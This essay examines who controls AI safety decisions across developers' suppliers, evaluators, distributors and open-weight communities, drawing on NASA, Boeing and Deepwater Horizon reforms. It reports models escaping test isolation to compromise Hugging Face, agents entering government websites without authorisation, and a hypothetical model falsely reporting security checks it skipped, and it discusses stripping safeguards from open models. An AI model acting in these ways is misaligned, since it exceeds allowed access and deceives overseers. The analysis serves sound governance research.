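Suppose a developer's guidelines require labellers to reject any answer that would help someone make a poison. The company that supplies the labellers earns a fixed sum per item, so it tells them to pass any answer they cannot judge within a minute. They comply, and the model learns a weaker rule than the one the safety body approved, even though the supplier never disputed the developer's policy and may not have realised it was changing it.

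A labeller who does notice may have trouble telling the developer. If she works for the supplier, her complaint might pass through a supervisor, a manager and whoever deals with the developer. If each of them passes on half the complaints they receive, the developer hears one in eight. The supplier also has a reason to keep quiet, since the complaint is evidence that it did the work badly.

The 2024 "right to warn" letter would not obviously help labellers, because its signers were current or former workers at the developers and wrote their requests with people like themselves in mind. Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, told the New York Times that whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity, but a careless labelling instruction may well be legal. A developer could solve much of this problem with a contract that lets labellers contact its safety staff directly and forbids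 the supplier to punish anyone who does.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators have better access to the developer than labellers do, but they usually need its permission to work. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, examined GPT-4o before launch. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* compares such testers to the dummies in a car crash test. The comparison is accurate in one respect, because the testers also have no say in whether the product is released.

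An evaluator's influence depends on who reads the results. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, recounts in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that OpenAI's board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards, though the company's testers knew.

Evaluators may also withhold criticism of developers. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and went on to lead METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. Mowshowitz's 2024 newsletter *OpenAI #8* quotes her as saying that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms beyond a few trusted people. She attributed this partly to confidentiality agreements and partly to developers' informal power, which could be as mild as being less keen to work with them. She also mentioned a more respectable motive, the wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Barnes had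 sold her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, but evaluators still need access to developers' new models.

In the same newsletter, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to go public. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her out before launches, even though they knew she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Both were discussing employees, and Askell's experience may not apply to outsiders, who have had less time to earn that trust and are easier to leave out.

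Testing is itself risky, and it is especially easy to lose track of who is responsible for safety at this stage. OpenAI gave its testers versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion. This makes sense because testers need to know what the model can do without safeguards, but it means that outsiders may be handling a model when it is least protected. A safety framework that covers public release and some internal use may not clearly cover testing by outsiders.

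OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation shows that agents can reach systems nobody meant them to reach. Suppose this happens while an outside firm is testing a developer's model. The firm believes it has sealed off the test environment, but a mistake in the settings leaves it connected to the internet, and the model enters a real company's network. The firm can point out that the developer supplied a model with weakened safeguards, and the developer can reply that the firm configured the network. The company whose network the model entered may have no contract with either of them.

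It is probably fairest to hold the evaluator responsible for the test environment and the developer responsible for deciding to hand over the model, including checking that the environment was secure. The two need to agree beforehand on who can stop the test and who must warn the owner of an affected system. Otherwise each may spend the first few hours of an incident waiting for the other to act.

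### Limited reach

Most of these cases look more like limited territorial reach than rival authority. A gap in reach may matter little until the land becomes valuable, as in Colombia before the coca trade grew. The India test was a little like that early period, since the model was weak by later standards. Much more is at stake when a distributor sells GPT-6 Astra to businesses. Campbell's point about precedents suggests establishing the rule before anyone has a strong reason to resist it.

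Unlike a state, which claims authority over its whole territory whether or not the inhabitants agree, a developer can hold a partner only to the rules that partner has accepted. A distributor that launches a product without review has done nothing wrong if its contract never required one. But a developer can often choose its partners by refusing to hand over the model, while few governments can choose their borders as freely.

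Whether a gap has become a rivalry depends on what happens when the developer objects. A labelling supplier would probably change its instructions, because it can lose the contract. An evaluator that disagrees with a launch can usually only criticise it. A large distributor, by contrast, has its own claim to authority, based on its licence and its own safety review, and can penalise a developer for refusing. Microsoft met those two parts of the test for a rival authority in 2022, but no public record shows the safety board giving an order that Microsoft then defied.

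The outcome of such a dispute would depend partly on who runs the model. A developer that runs it on its own servers can cut off a partner within minutes. If the partner runs it, the developer has to ask the partner to stop, and a partner that believes its product is safe and its contract is sound may refuse.

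## Do open-source communities undercut a developer's safety rules?

A developer can usually identify a distributor or labelling firm that breaks its rules and end the contract. But once it publishes a model's weights (the trained parameters), it may never learn who has a copy. The people who modify and share these copies often have their own principles about openness, so they could be a rival authority, or they could just be beyond the developer's reach.

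### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Before publication, a developer has as much control over an open-weight model as over any other. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, choose who tests it and cancel the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats publishing weights as a change that can require a new safety assessment. It also suggests that testers train an open-weight model further, because outsiders will be able to do the same.

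A developer loses most of its control over how a model is used once it publishes the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) points out that deployment safeguards work only while the developer securely holds the weights. On its own servers, a developer can filter answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace a faulty model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The copy is still trained to refuse some requests, but users can remove that behavior.

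A developer can still restrict use through its licence. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 under a licence it wrote itself, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, describes as fairly generous but not open-source. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with acceptable-use rules were gaining download share from models that anyone could use freely.

To enforce such rules, a developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them. Someone who runs a model on their own computer sends the developer no record of what they ask it. They may not have got the model from the developer either, since 7 per cent of downloads went to models derived from an original through two or more rounds of changes. Licences probably work best against established companies, which have assets to lose, and worst against an anonymous person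 planning a crime.

Meta lost control of its LLaMA model without releasing it to the public. In February 2023, it offered the model to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them for Meta to limit who used the model.

### The releases of 2026

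Developers now publish much larger models on purpose. Mistral, a French company, previewed its trillion-parameter Large 4 on 6 October. It planned to test the model for about three weeks with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral could still have withheld the weights during those weeks, but it released them later that month.

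Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's own work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
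| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

Amazon ran these tests itself and was promoting Ergo, although Kimi did better on two of the three. The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the task. If a safety body withholds a model because of its coding ability, people may be able to download a similar one. Withholding a model that is good at scientific work would have more effect.

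### Counting models without safeguards

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at the AI security company 10a Labs counted models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. They searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for project pages published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A language model sorted 17,727 candidates and kept 12,360, including 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made to run on ordinary computers.

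*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model pages on the site on 28 February 2026, so the modified models made up less than half of one per cent. But a few thousand models are enough for anyone who wants one, and the number is growing faster. People published about 89 original modified models a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

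Copies make these models hard to remove. Suppose the authorities have a 0.9 probability of removing each version of a model, whether original or copy, independently of the rest. They would then remove an original and both of its copies 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). One prolific producer's models had about nine copies each, which lowers the figure to 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), even before counting private downloads. After Garcia and colleagues collected their data, an account with 936 compressed copies vanished from Hugging Face, but other people's copies of its models remained available. Sites may do better to concentrate on the people who make copies, because three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed versions, while at least 1,055 people or groups produced originals.

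Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a modified model. They classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75 per cent could serve good or bad purposes, and general chatbots were the largest group. These figures do not show how many people used the applications or whether anyone came to harm. A language model sorted the applications, and no person checked the results. The search also missed private projects and several other sites.

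Garcia and colleagues counted 3,471 originals and kept 12,360 pages. Two earlier studies they summarise reported totals between those figures. Sokhansanj (2025) examined 8,608 modified models and found that they complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Lin and colleagues (2025) identified about 11,000. The totals probably differ partly because researchers disagree about what to count as a separate model.

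No single country could cut off the supply. Models of Chinese origin made up 1 per cent of new modified releases in early 2024 and 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since.

The counts are less informative about the newest releases. About 41 per cent of the modified models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Ergo has 1.1 trillion, so at one byte per parameter it takes up 1.1 terabytes. A criminal group could rent servers big enough to run it, but most hobbyists would not bother to.

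### What the community believes

No organisation or person speaks for everyone who shares open models. Hugging Face says it aims to "advance and democratize" AI through open source and open science. In 2023 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signers argued that open models let independent researchers look for dangers, make public scrutiny easier and help newcomers compete with a few large companies.

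Companies use similar language to sell their products. Amazon reported that customers had told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI". Mistral promotes Large 4 as "sovereign AI" that organisations can run on their own servers. This argument is supported by what happened in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone and its customers lost access at once. People with a downloaded model would have kept access, but nobody could have recalled their copies if the model had been as dangerous as officials feared.

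Good evidence supports the claim about independent research. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made open models, including one built on LLaMA, answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. The researchers told the companies before publishing, so developers of closed models learned of a weakness from work on open ones. Such research can also help people who want to remove safeguards. Garcia and colleagues trace one common technique for doing so to academic work on how models represent refusal.

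Keeping weights private does not guarantee that a model stays contained, and a closed developer's testing can harm the open community. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to attack it.

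### How a competitor's release can change a developer's rules

Developers of closed models can ignore the open-source community's principles, but some have safety rules that take other companies' releases into account. Their argument depends on marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the added risk of releasing a model openly, compared with existing alternatives. If a free model can already help someone attack a computer network, another with the same ability may add little danger.

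The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases its scrutiny of an open release on how the model's capabilities compare with those of the best closed models. A model more capable than those would get the most thorough testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while a much weaker one would get a simpler evaluation. This seems a sensible use of limited staff, but most evaluations still don't compare a new model systematically with existing ones.

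Judging each release by its marginal risk can also justify a long series of small mistakes, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose each release adds 5 per cent to the existing risk, and every developer considers that acceptable. After 15 releases, the risk has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). The report proposes setting a fixed limit on total risk before making such comparisons.

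OpenAI added a clause of this kind in April 2025. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. To make such a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

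The last condition prevents two companies from taking turns to undercut each other, but it offers less protection against open-weight releases. If a competitor's closed model blocks 70 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI's has to block more. If the competitor publishes its weights and someone makes an altered copy that blocks only 10 per cent, OpenAI could argue that 11 per cent is enough. The clause does not specify whether to compare against the original model or the altered copy, which leaves much to OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk.

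OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and its conduct in 2026 suggests that competitive pressure does not always override safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks while it improved security after the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in August. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards for Astra because the model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

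### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic went further and removed a promise from its original policy, which implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to a passage that PC Gamer quoted. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the 2023 version allowed looser rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

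Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies to act, and governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest security standard as "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

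Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, warns that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this has not yet happened, which means Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. In other cases, it may pause but has not promised to.

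A single company could cancel either commitment by catching up with Anthropic or by neglecting safety. It could do so by publishing an open-weight model, without contacting Anthropic. Amazon's comparison does not show that Kimi or Ergo is capable enough to have this effect.

Arguments about competitors also change who makes the decision at Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the company's risk reports, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve them when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This check is useful because executives who want to launch have a reason to exaggerate how careless their competitors are. It works only if someone admits that the comparison played a major role, and the same executives would probably be the first to judge whether it did.

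Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed the revision rather negatively. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. They became more positive on closer study because Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections, they doubted that it would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

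Their point about honesty is fair, but an unconditional promise to pause was valuable partly because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publicly report that risk across the industry is high and still release its model. Williams and Freund expect that to attract much less attention than a pause would.

### Rivals, competitors and people outside the firm

The open-source community meets the first part of the test for a rival authority because it claims legitimacy based on openness and independent scrutiny. But it has little power to punish a developer. Users can abandon an open model whose safeguards annoy them, which might matter to Amazon or Mistral, but they can't put similar pressure on a company that never publishes its weights. No developer's staff are known to have followed the community's wishes over a safety body's decision.

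Most people who modify a downloaded model are outside the developer's jurisdiction. They break no rule if the licence allows the change. If it forbids the change, they resemble the smugglers in Zambia, who cost the treasury money without seeking to replace the government. In either case they weaken the developer's safeguards, and a safety body should expect this when it decides whether to publish a model.

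Moonshot is more like a neighbouring state. Its releases may lead OpenAI or Anthropic to relax a rule, but the leaders of those companies would make the change themselves, under clauses they approved and could delete. A company's leaders remain responsible when they lower its safeguards because of a competitor.

Belief in openness could produce a true rival authority inside a company. Suppose a review board votes to keep a model's weights private, and a group of engineers publishes them anyway, with colleagues' help, because they think the company's mission requires it. The board could dismiss the engineers, but it could not get the weights back. The LLaMA leak was not such a case, as far as anyone knows, because whoever posted the link did not persuade Meta's staff to follow a different rule.

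## Should rival authorities be subordinated, incorporated or left independent?

When a group can defy a developer's safety body, the developer can put everyone under one safety decision-maker, much as Putzel and Di John would rank the state's law above every chief. It can give the group a defined role in the formal process, as Tanzania did with the sungusungu. Or it can protect the group as an independent check on the safety body and on management. Accident investigators in spaceflight, aviation and offshore drilling have seen versions of all three arrangements fail.

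### The case for each

The best argument for a single decision-maker is clarity. If only one body can approve a release, a distributor cannot say it thought someone else had agreed. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes something close to this, amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The main objection is that the decision then depends on what that body knows. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, gets much of its information from the executives it oversees.

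Defined roles bring in people who understand the product. An engineer who helped to train a model may notice a fault that a director would miss, and may accept a delay more readily if she took part in the decision. But someone who reviews a product for a safety body while working for the product team answers to both, and usually only the product team sets her salary.

Independent checks are useful because they can catch what the main safety body misses. They can also be wrong, and the protection that lets them resist pressure makes their mistakes harder to correct. This is one reason Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change its trust's powers without the trustees' consent. But a check that cannot delay anything is too weak, because busy managers can acknowledge its views and proceed anyway.

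### NASA after Columbia

A piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but shuttle programme managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have proved it. Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and waivers of those requirements. It also bought its safety services from NASA's safety offices, so the people checking the programme depended on it for money. One official in Houston advised the programme on safety and then ran a review of the same work for headquarters. An informal chain of command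 had also developed outside the rules.

NASA therefore already had something like a single decision-maker, but it was the part of the agency responsible for meeting the schedule. Putting everyone under one authority helps only if that authority's other responsibilities don't prevent it from saying no.

The investigators recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, that would own the technical standards, have sole power to waive them, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The investigators pointed to the US Navy, which separates technical authority from programme management and had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. They also cited the Aerospace Corporation,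 which independently verifies Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9 per cent of the time, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the Air Force and commercial customers may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

NASA first gave selected engineers a "warrant" over a technical subject, and they neither reported to programme managers nor drew on programme money. According to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), some people complained privately about how long the warrant holders were taking before the shuttle's return to flight, although the head of the mission management team praised them. NASA later replaced this arrangement with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents these authorities as the agency's way of carrying out the investigators' recommendation.

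*The Role of Governance*, by Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator from 2005 to 2009, explains that the agency's technical and programme chains of command met only at the top. Before a shuttle flight in 2006, programme managers decided to launch, and technical officials appealed because they were again worried about foam. The dispute reached Griffin, who thought this showed the system was working. He approved the launch and the crew came home safely, although one safe flight does not show that the objectors had misjudged the risk.

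The separation remained formally in place, but it came under strain in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule developed thruster faults while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes investigators who found that the technical authorities felt undervalued or ignored, and that programme leaders seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone. One person recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?" It took what the investigators called "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before NASA decided how to bring the crew home. Starliner returned without the astronauts, who came back on another spacecraft.

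One can read this as a failure of the Columbia reform or as a late success. The technical authorities could not make programme leaders listen, but there was still a way to bypass them, which the engineers in 2003 had not found. Jared Isaacman, NASA's current administrator, said advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

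An independent authority also needs staff. NASA's safety advisers now list adequate resources among the requirements for such an authority, along with independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards and committed leaders (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026)). Budget cuts are set to leave NASA with its smallest workforce since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

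### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The FAA had a good reason to incorporate Boeing's staff on such a large scale, because it did not have enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner itself.

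In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported conflicts of interest among the authorised employees, some of whom had failed to pass important information to the FAA. One had agreed with a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, since presenting it that way might have led to more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts.

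Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it, and the law forbids manufacturers to interfere with them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish people through their pay or their place on a furlough list.

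The reform has lasted so far, though it is hard to say how well it works. The January 2024 accident in which a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight is weak evidence about design certification, because it was mainly a manufacturing failure. The FAA also still uses delegation. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let the company resume for some of them.

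An AI developer that appoints safety reviewers inside its product teams would face much the same difficulty. It could reduce that difficulty by having the safety body set the reviewers' pay and decide whether to move them to another job.

### Divided responsibility at Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

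A presidential commission reported in January 2011 that management failures at all three companies had caused the blowout. Some of Halliburton's lab tests had shown that the cement mixture was unstable. Halliburton sent BP one of these results without pointing it out, and BP apparently did not ask about it. Transocean had come close to a similar accident in the North Sea four months earlier but had not adequately passed the lesson on to this crew. On the last day, BP and Transocean staff together misread a pressure test that should have stopped the work.

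BP, as operator, already had overall responsibility for the well, so this is not an argument for putting one party in charge. BP lacked a reliable way to learn what its contractors knew. A developer with an unquestioned right to approve every release could have the same problem if its distributor and its labelling supplier each did not report a worrying result.

The government broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety. A 2013 rule also gave offshore operators until June 2014 to name the person with ultimate authority over work on each facility and to give every worker the right to stop a job that posed an immediate danger. I find this rule the most useful of the reforms for AI developers because it combines a clear chain of command with an independent right to object.

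Other parts of the response were less durable. Congress never created the politically insulated safety agency that the commission wanted. Regulators loosened some well-control rules in 2019 and tightened some again in 2023.

### Internal audit

Internal audit is mainly meant to deal with executives who avoid a safety review, though it can also uncover contractors who avoid one. The auditors work for the company but report to its directors. They check whether the company's controls exist and whether people use them.

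*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audits into three levels. Auditors can examine the models, for example by checking whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what it should. They can also examine the systems around the models, such as access controls and monitoring, or the company's governance, including whether the right people approved a release with the right information. Governance audits are the cheapest and go out of date most slowly, but they can miss a technical failure when the paperwork is in order. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its security policies before its 2017 data breach but had left a known weakness unrepaired.

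Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with insiders, and the specialists make the findings more credible. Timing is a harder problem, because companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but leading developers were releasing a major model about every 110 days. Roughly three releases could therefore pass between audits, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks.

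The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to set up such a function. Commitment 8 requires companies that sign to make someone responsible for assuring that their handling of systemic risk is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can use an internal team, outsiders or both.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that developers mostly commissioned tests of particular models and obtained security certificates. They found little sign of assurance covering the whole company. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk went further than most, but it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions rather than direct inspection of the sensitive evidence.

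In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the developer would choose and pay its own auditor, and that hardly anyone is qualified to do the job yet. Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five leading developers. That seems a reasonable alternative, although the government would need to hire many of the same scarce experts.

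### Confidential reporting

Whistleblower protection helps employees tell the safety body bad news that their managers withhold. It also gives worried employees an alternative to threatening to resign or calling a reporter.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter.

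The protection is fairly narrow. It may not cover a salesperson who happens to discover a falsified test, or a labeller who works for a supplier. European law covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. The European AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. But the directive generally protects people only if they report a breach of the law, and a reckless release may not be one.

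OpenAI's proposed federal law would also protect whistleblowers while replacing state laws on the same risks. Khan points out that the proposal never defines "severe risk", one of the terms that determine which reports it protects. An employee could therefore learn only in court that the law didn't cover the risk she reported.

As far as is publicly known, no report under either the Californian or the European law has delayed a release. That is weak evidence of failure, because the laws are new and a confidential report that worked might never become public.

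### Contracts and pay

Contract terms can bind distributors and suppliers that a developer's own rules do not reach. A useful clause would require approval before anyone outside the two companies uses the model, even in a small trial, and would let the developer suspend access during a dispute. OpenAI and Microsoft already had an approval rule before the test in India, so the clause also needs a consequence for breaking it. The developer could, for example, withhold the final version of a model until its safety body has approved the distributor's product.

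Payment terms also affect safety. NASA paid Boeing a fixed price of $4.2 billion to develop Starliner, and Boeing had to cover most of the extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025. Under such a contract, the company pays for much of the additional testing itself. NASA's safety advisers concluded that the contracts for Starliner and its SpaceX counterpart had affected engineering staffing, verification and openness. A labelling supplier paid per item has a similar incentive to rush.

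Because most contracts between developers and distributors are confidential, outsiders can't tell how common safety clauses are or whether anyone enforces them.

Pay rules can change the incentives of managers and employees who would lose money from a delay. A company can stop linking bonuses to launch dates, or hold back part of a bonus until a model has been in use for a year without a serious incident. Anthropic applied a version of this principle when it chose trustees with no financial stake in the company. There is little public evidence that developers apply it to the managers who run releases.

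Rewarding safety directly can go wrong. Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, because the company had done well on its statistical measures of safety. If an AI developer paid people for a low number of reported incidents, they might just report fewer of them.

Bonuses may also matter less than shares, because no ordinary bonus rule will make someone with millions of dollars in shares indifferent to a delay. Limiting the shares held by the few people who sign off on releases is probably more practical than changing everyone's pay.

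### Following one objection

Suppose an engineer discovers, nine days before a launch, that a model sometimes reports having run security checks that it skipped. Her team leader suspects her test is flawed, and the product manager wants to keep the launch date.

With a single decision-maker, an employee with an objection tells her team leader, who tells the product manager, who tells the head of safety, who briefs the committee that approves releases. Her objection could be lost at any of these steps, or weakened until it no longer sounds serious. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, a 40-minute briefing on the foam strike had shrunk to three minutes by the time it reached the mission's managers.

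If the engineer is formally the team's safety reviewer, the launch needs her signature, and she doesn't have to rely on anyone else to relay her concerns. But she might sign under pressure. Her manager might also find another reviewer, or describe the model as a minor update that doesn't need a signature, much as Boeing avoided calling MCAS a new function.

If the check is independent, she sends her results to an auditor who reports to the directors. The product manager cannot block them, but the auditor may not understand the test, or may need three weeks to investigate when the launch is nine days away.

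To make the comparison easier, suppose some invented numbers. She is willing to object with probability 0.7, each person in the chain passes on her concern with probability 0.8, and managers fail to get around her signature with probability 0.7. The auditor understands the problem with probability 0.8 and reports it in time with probability 0.7.

| Design | Calculation | Chance that the objection reaches someone able to delay the launch, or blocks it |
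|---|---|---|
| Single decision-maker | 0.7 × 0.8³ | 36 per cent |
| Defined role | 0.7 × 0.7 | 49 per cent |
| Independent check | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 39 per cent |
| All three together | 0.7 × (1 − 0.49 × 0.30 × 0.44) | 65 per cent |

The last row multiplies the chances that each route fails, which assumes the failures are unrelated. They often won't be, since a manager who can frighten a reviewer may frighten the auditor too. Even so, the combination does better than any single design. The combined figure cannot exceed 70 per cent, because an engineer who is afraid to object will use none of the routes. If legal protection and sensible pay rules raised her willingness from 0.7 to 0.9, the combined figure would be 84 per cent.

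A company that combines these designs must rank the authorities, or it will create the competition it wanted to avoid. Offshore operators separate the right to stop work from the authority to resume it. A developer could similarly let the reviewer or the auditor hold a release for a few days, but allow only the release committee to lift the hold and require it to give written reasons.

The committee might still decide that the engineer's test was flawed and approve the launch. If she then persuaded enough colleagues to refuse to carry it out, they would be acting as a rival authority, even if they were right about the model. She could instead take her results to California's attorney general, and if SB 53 covered both her job and the danger, the company could not take away her right to do so.
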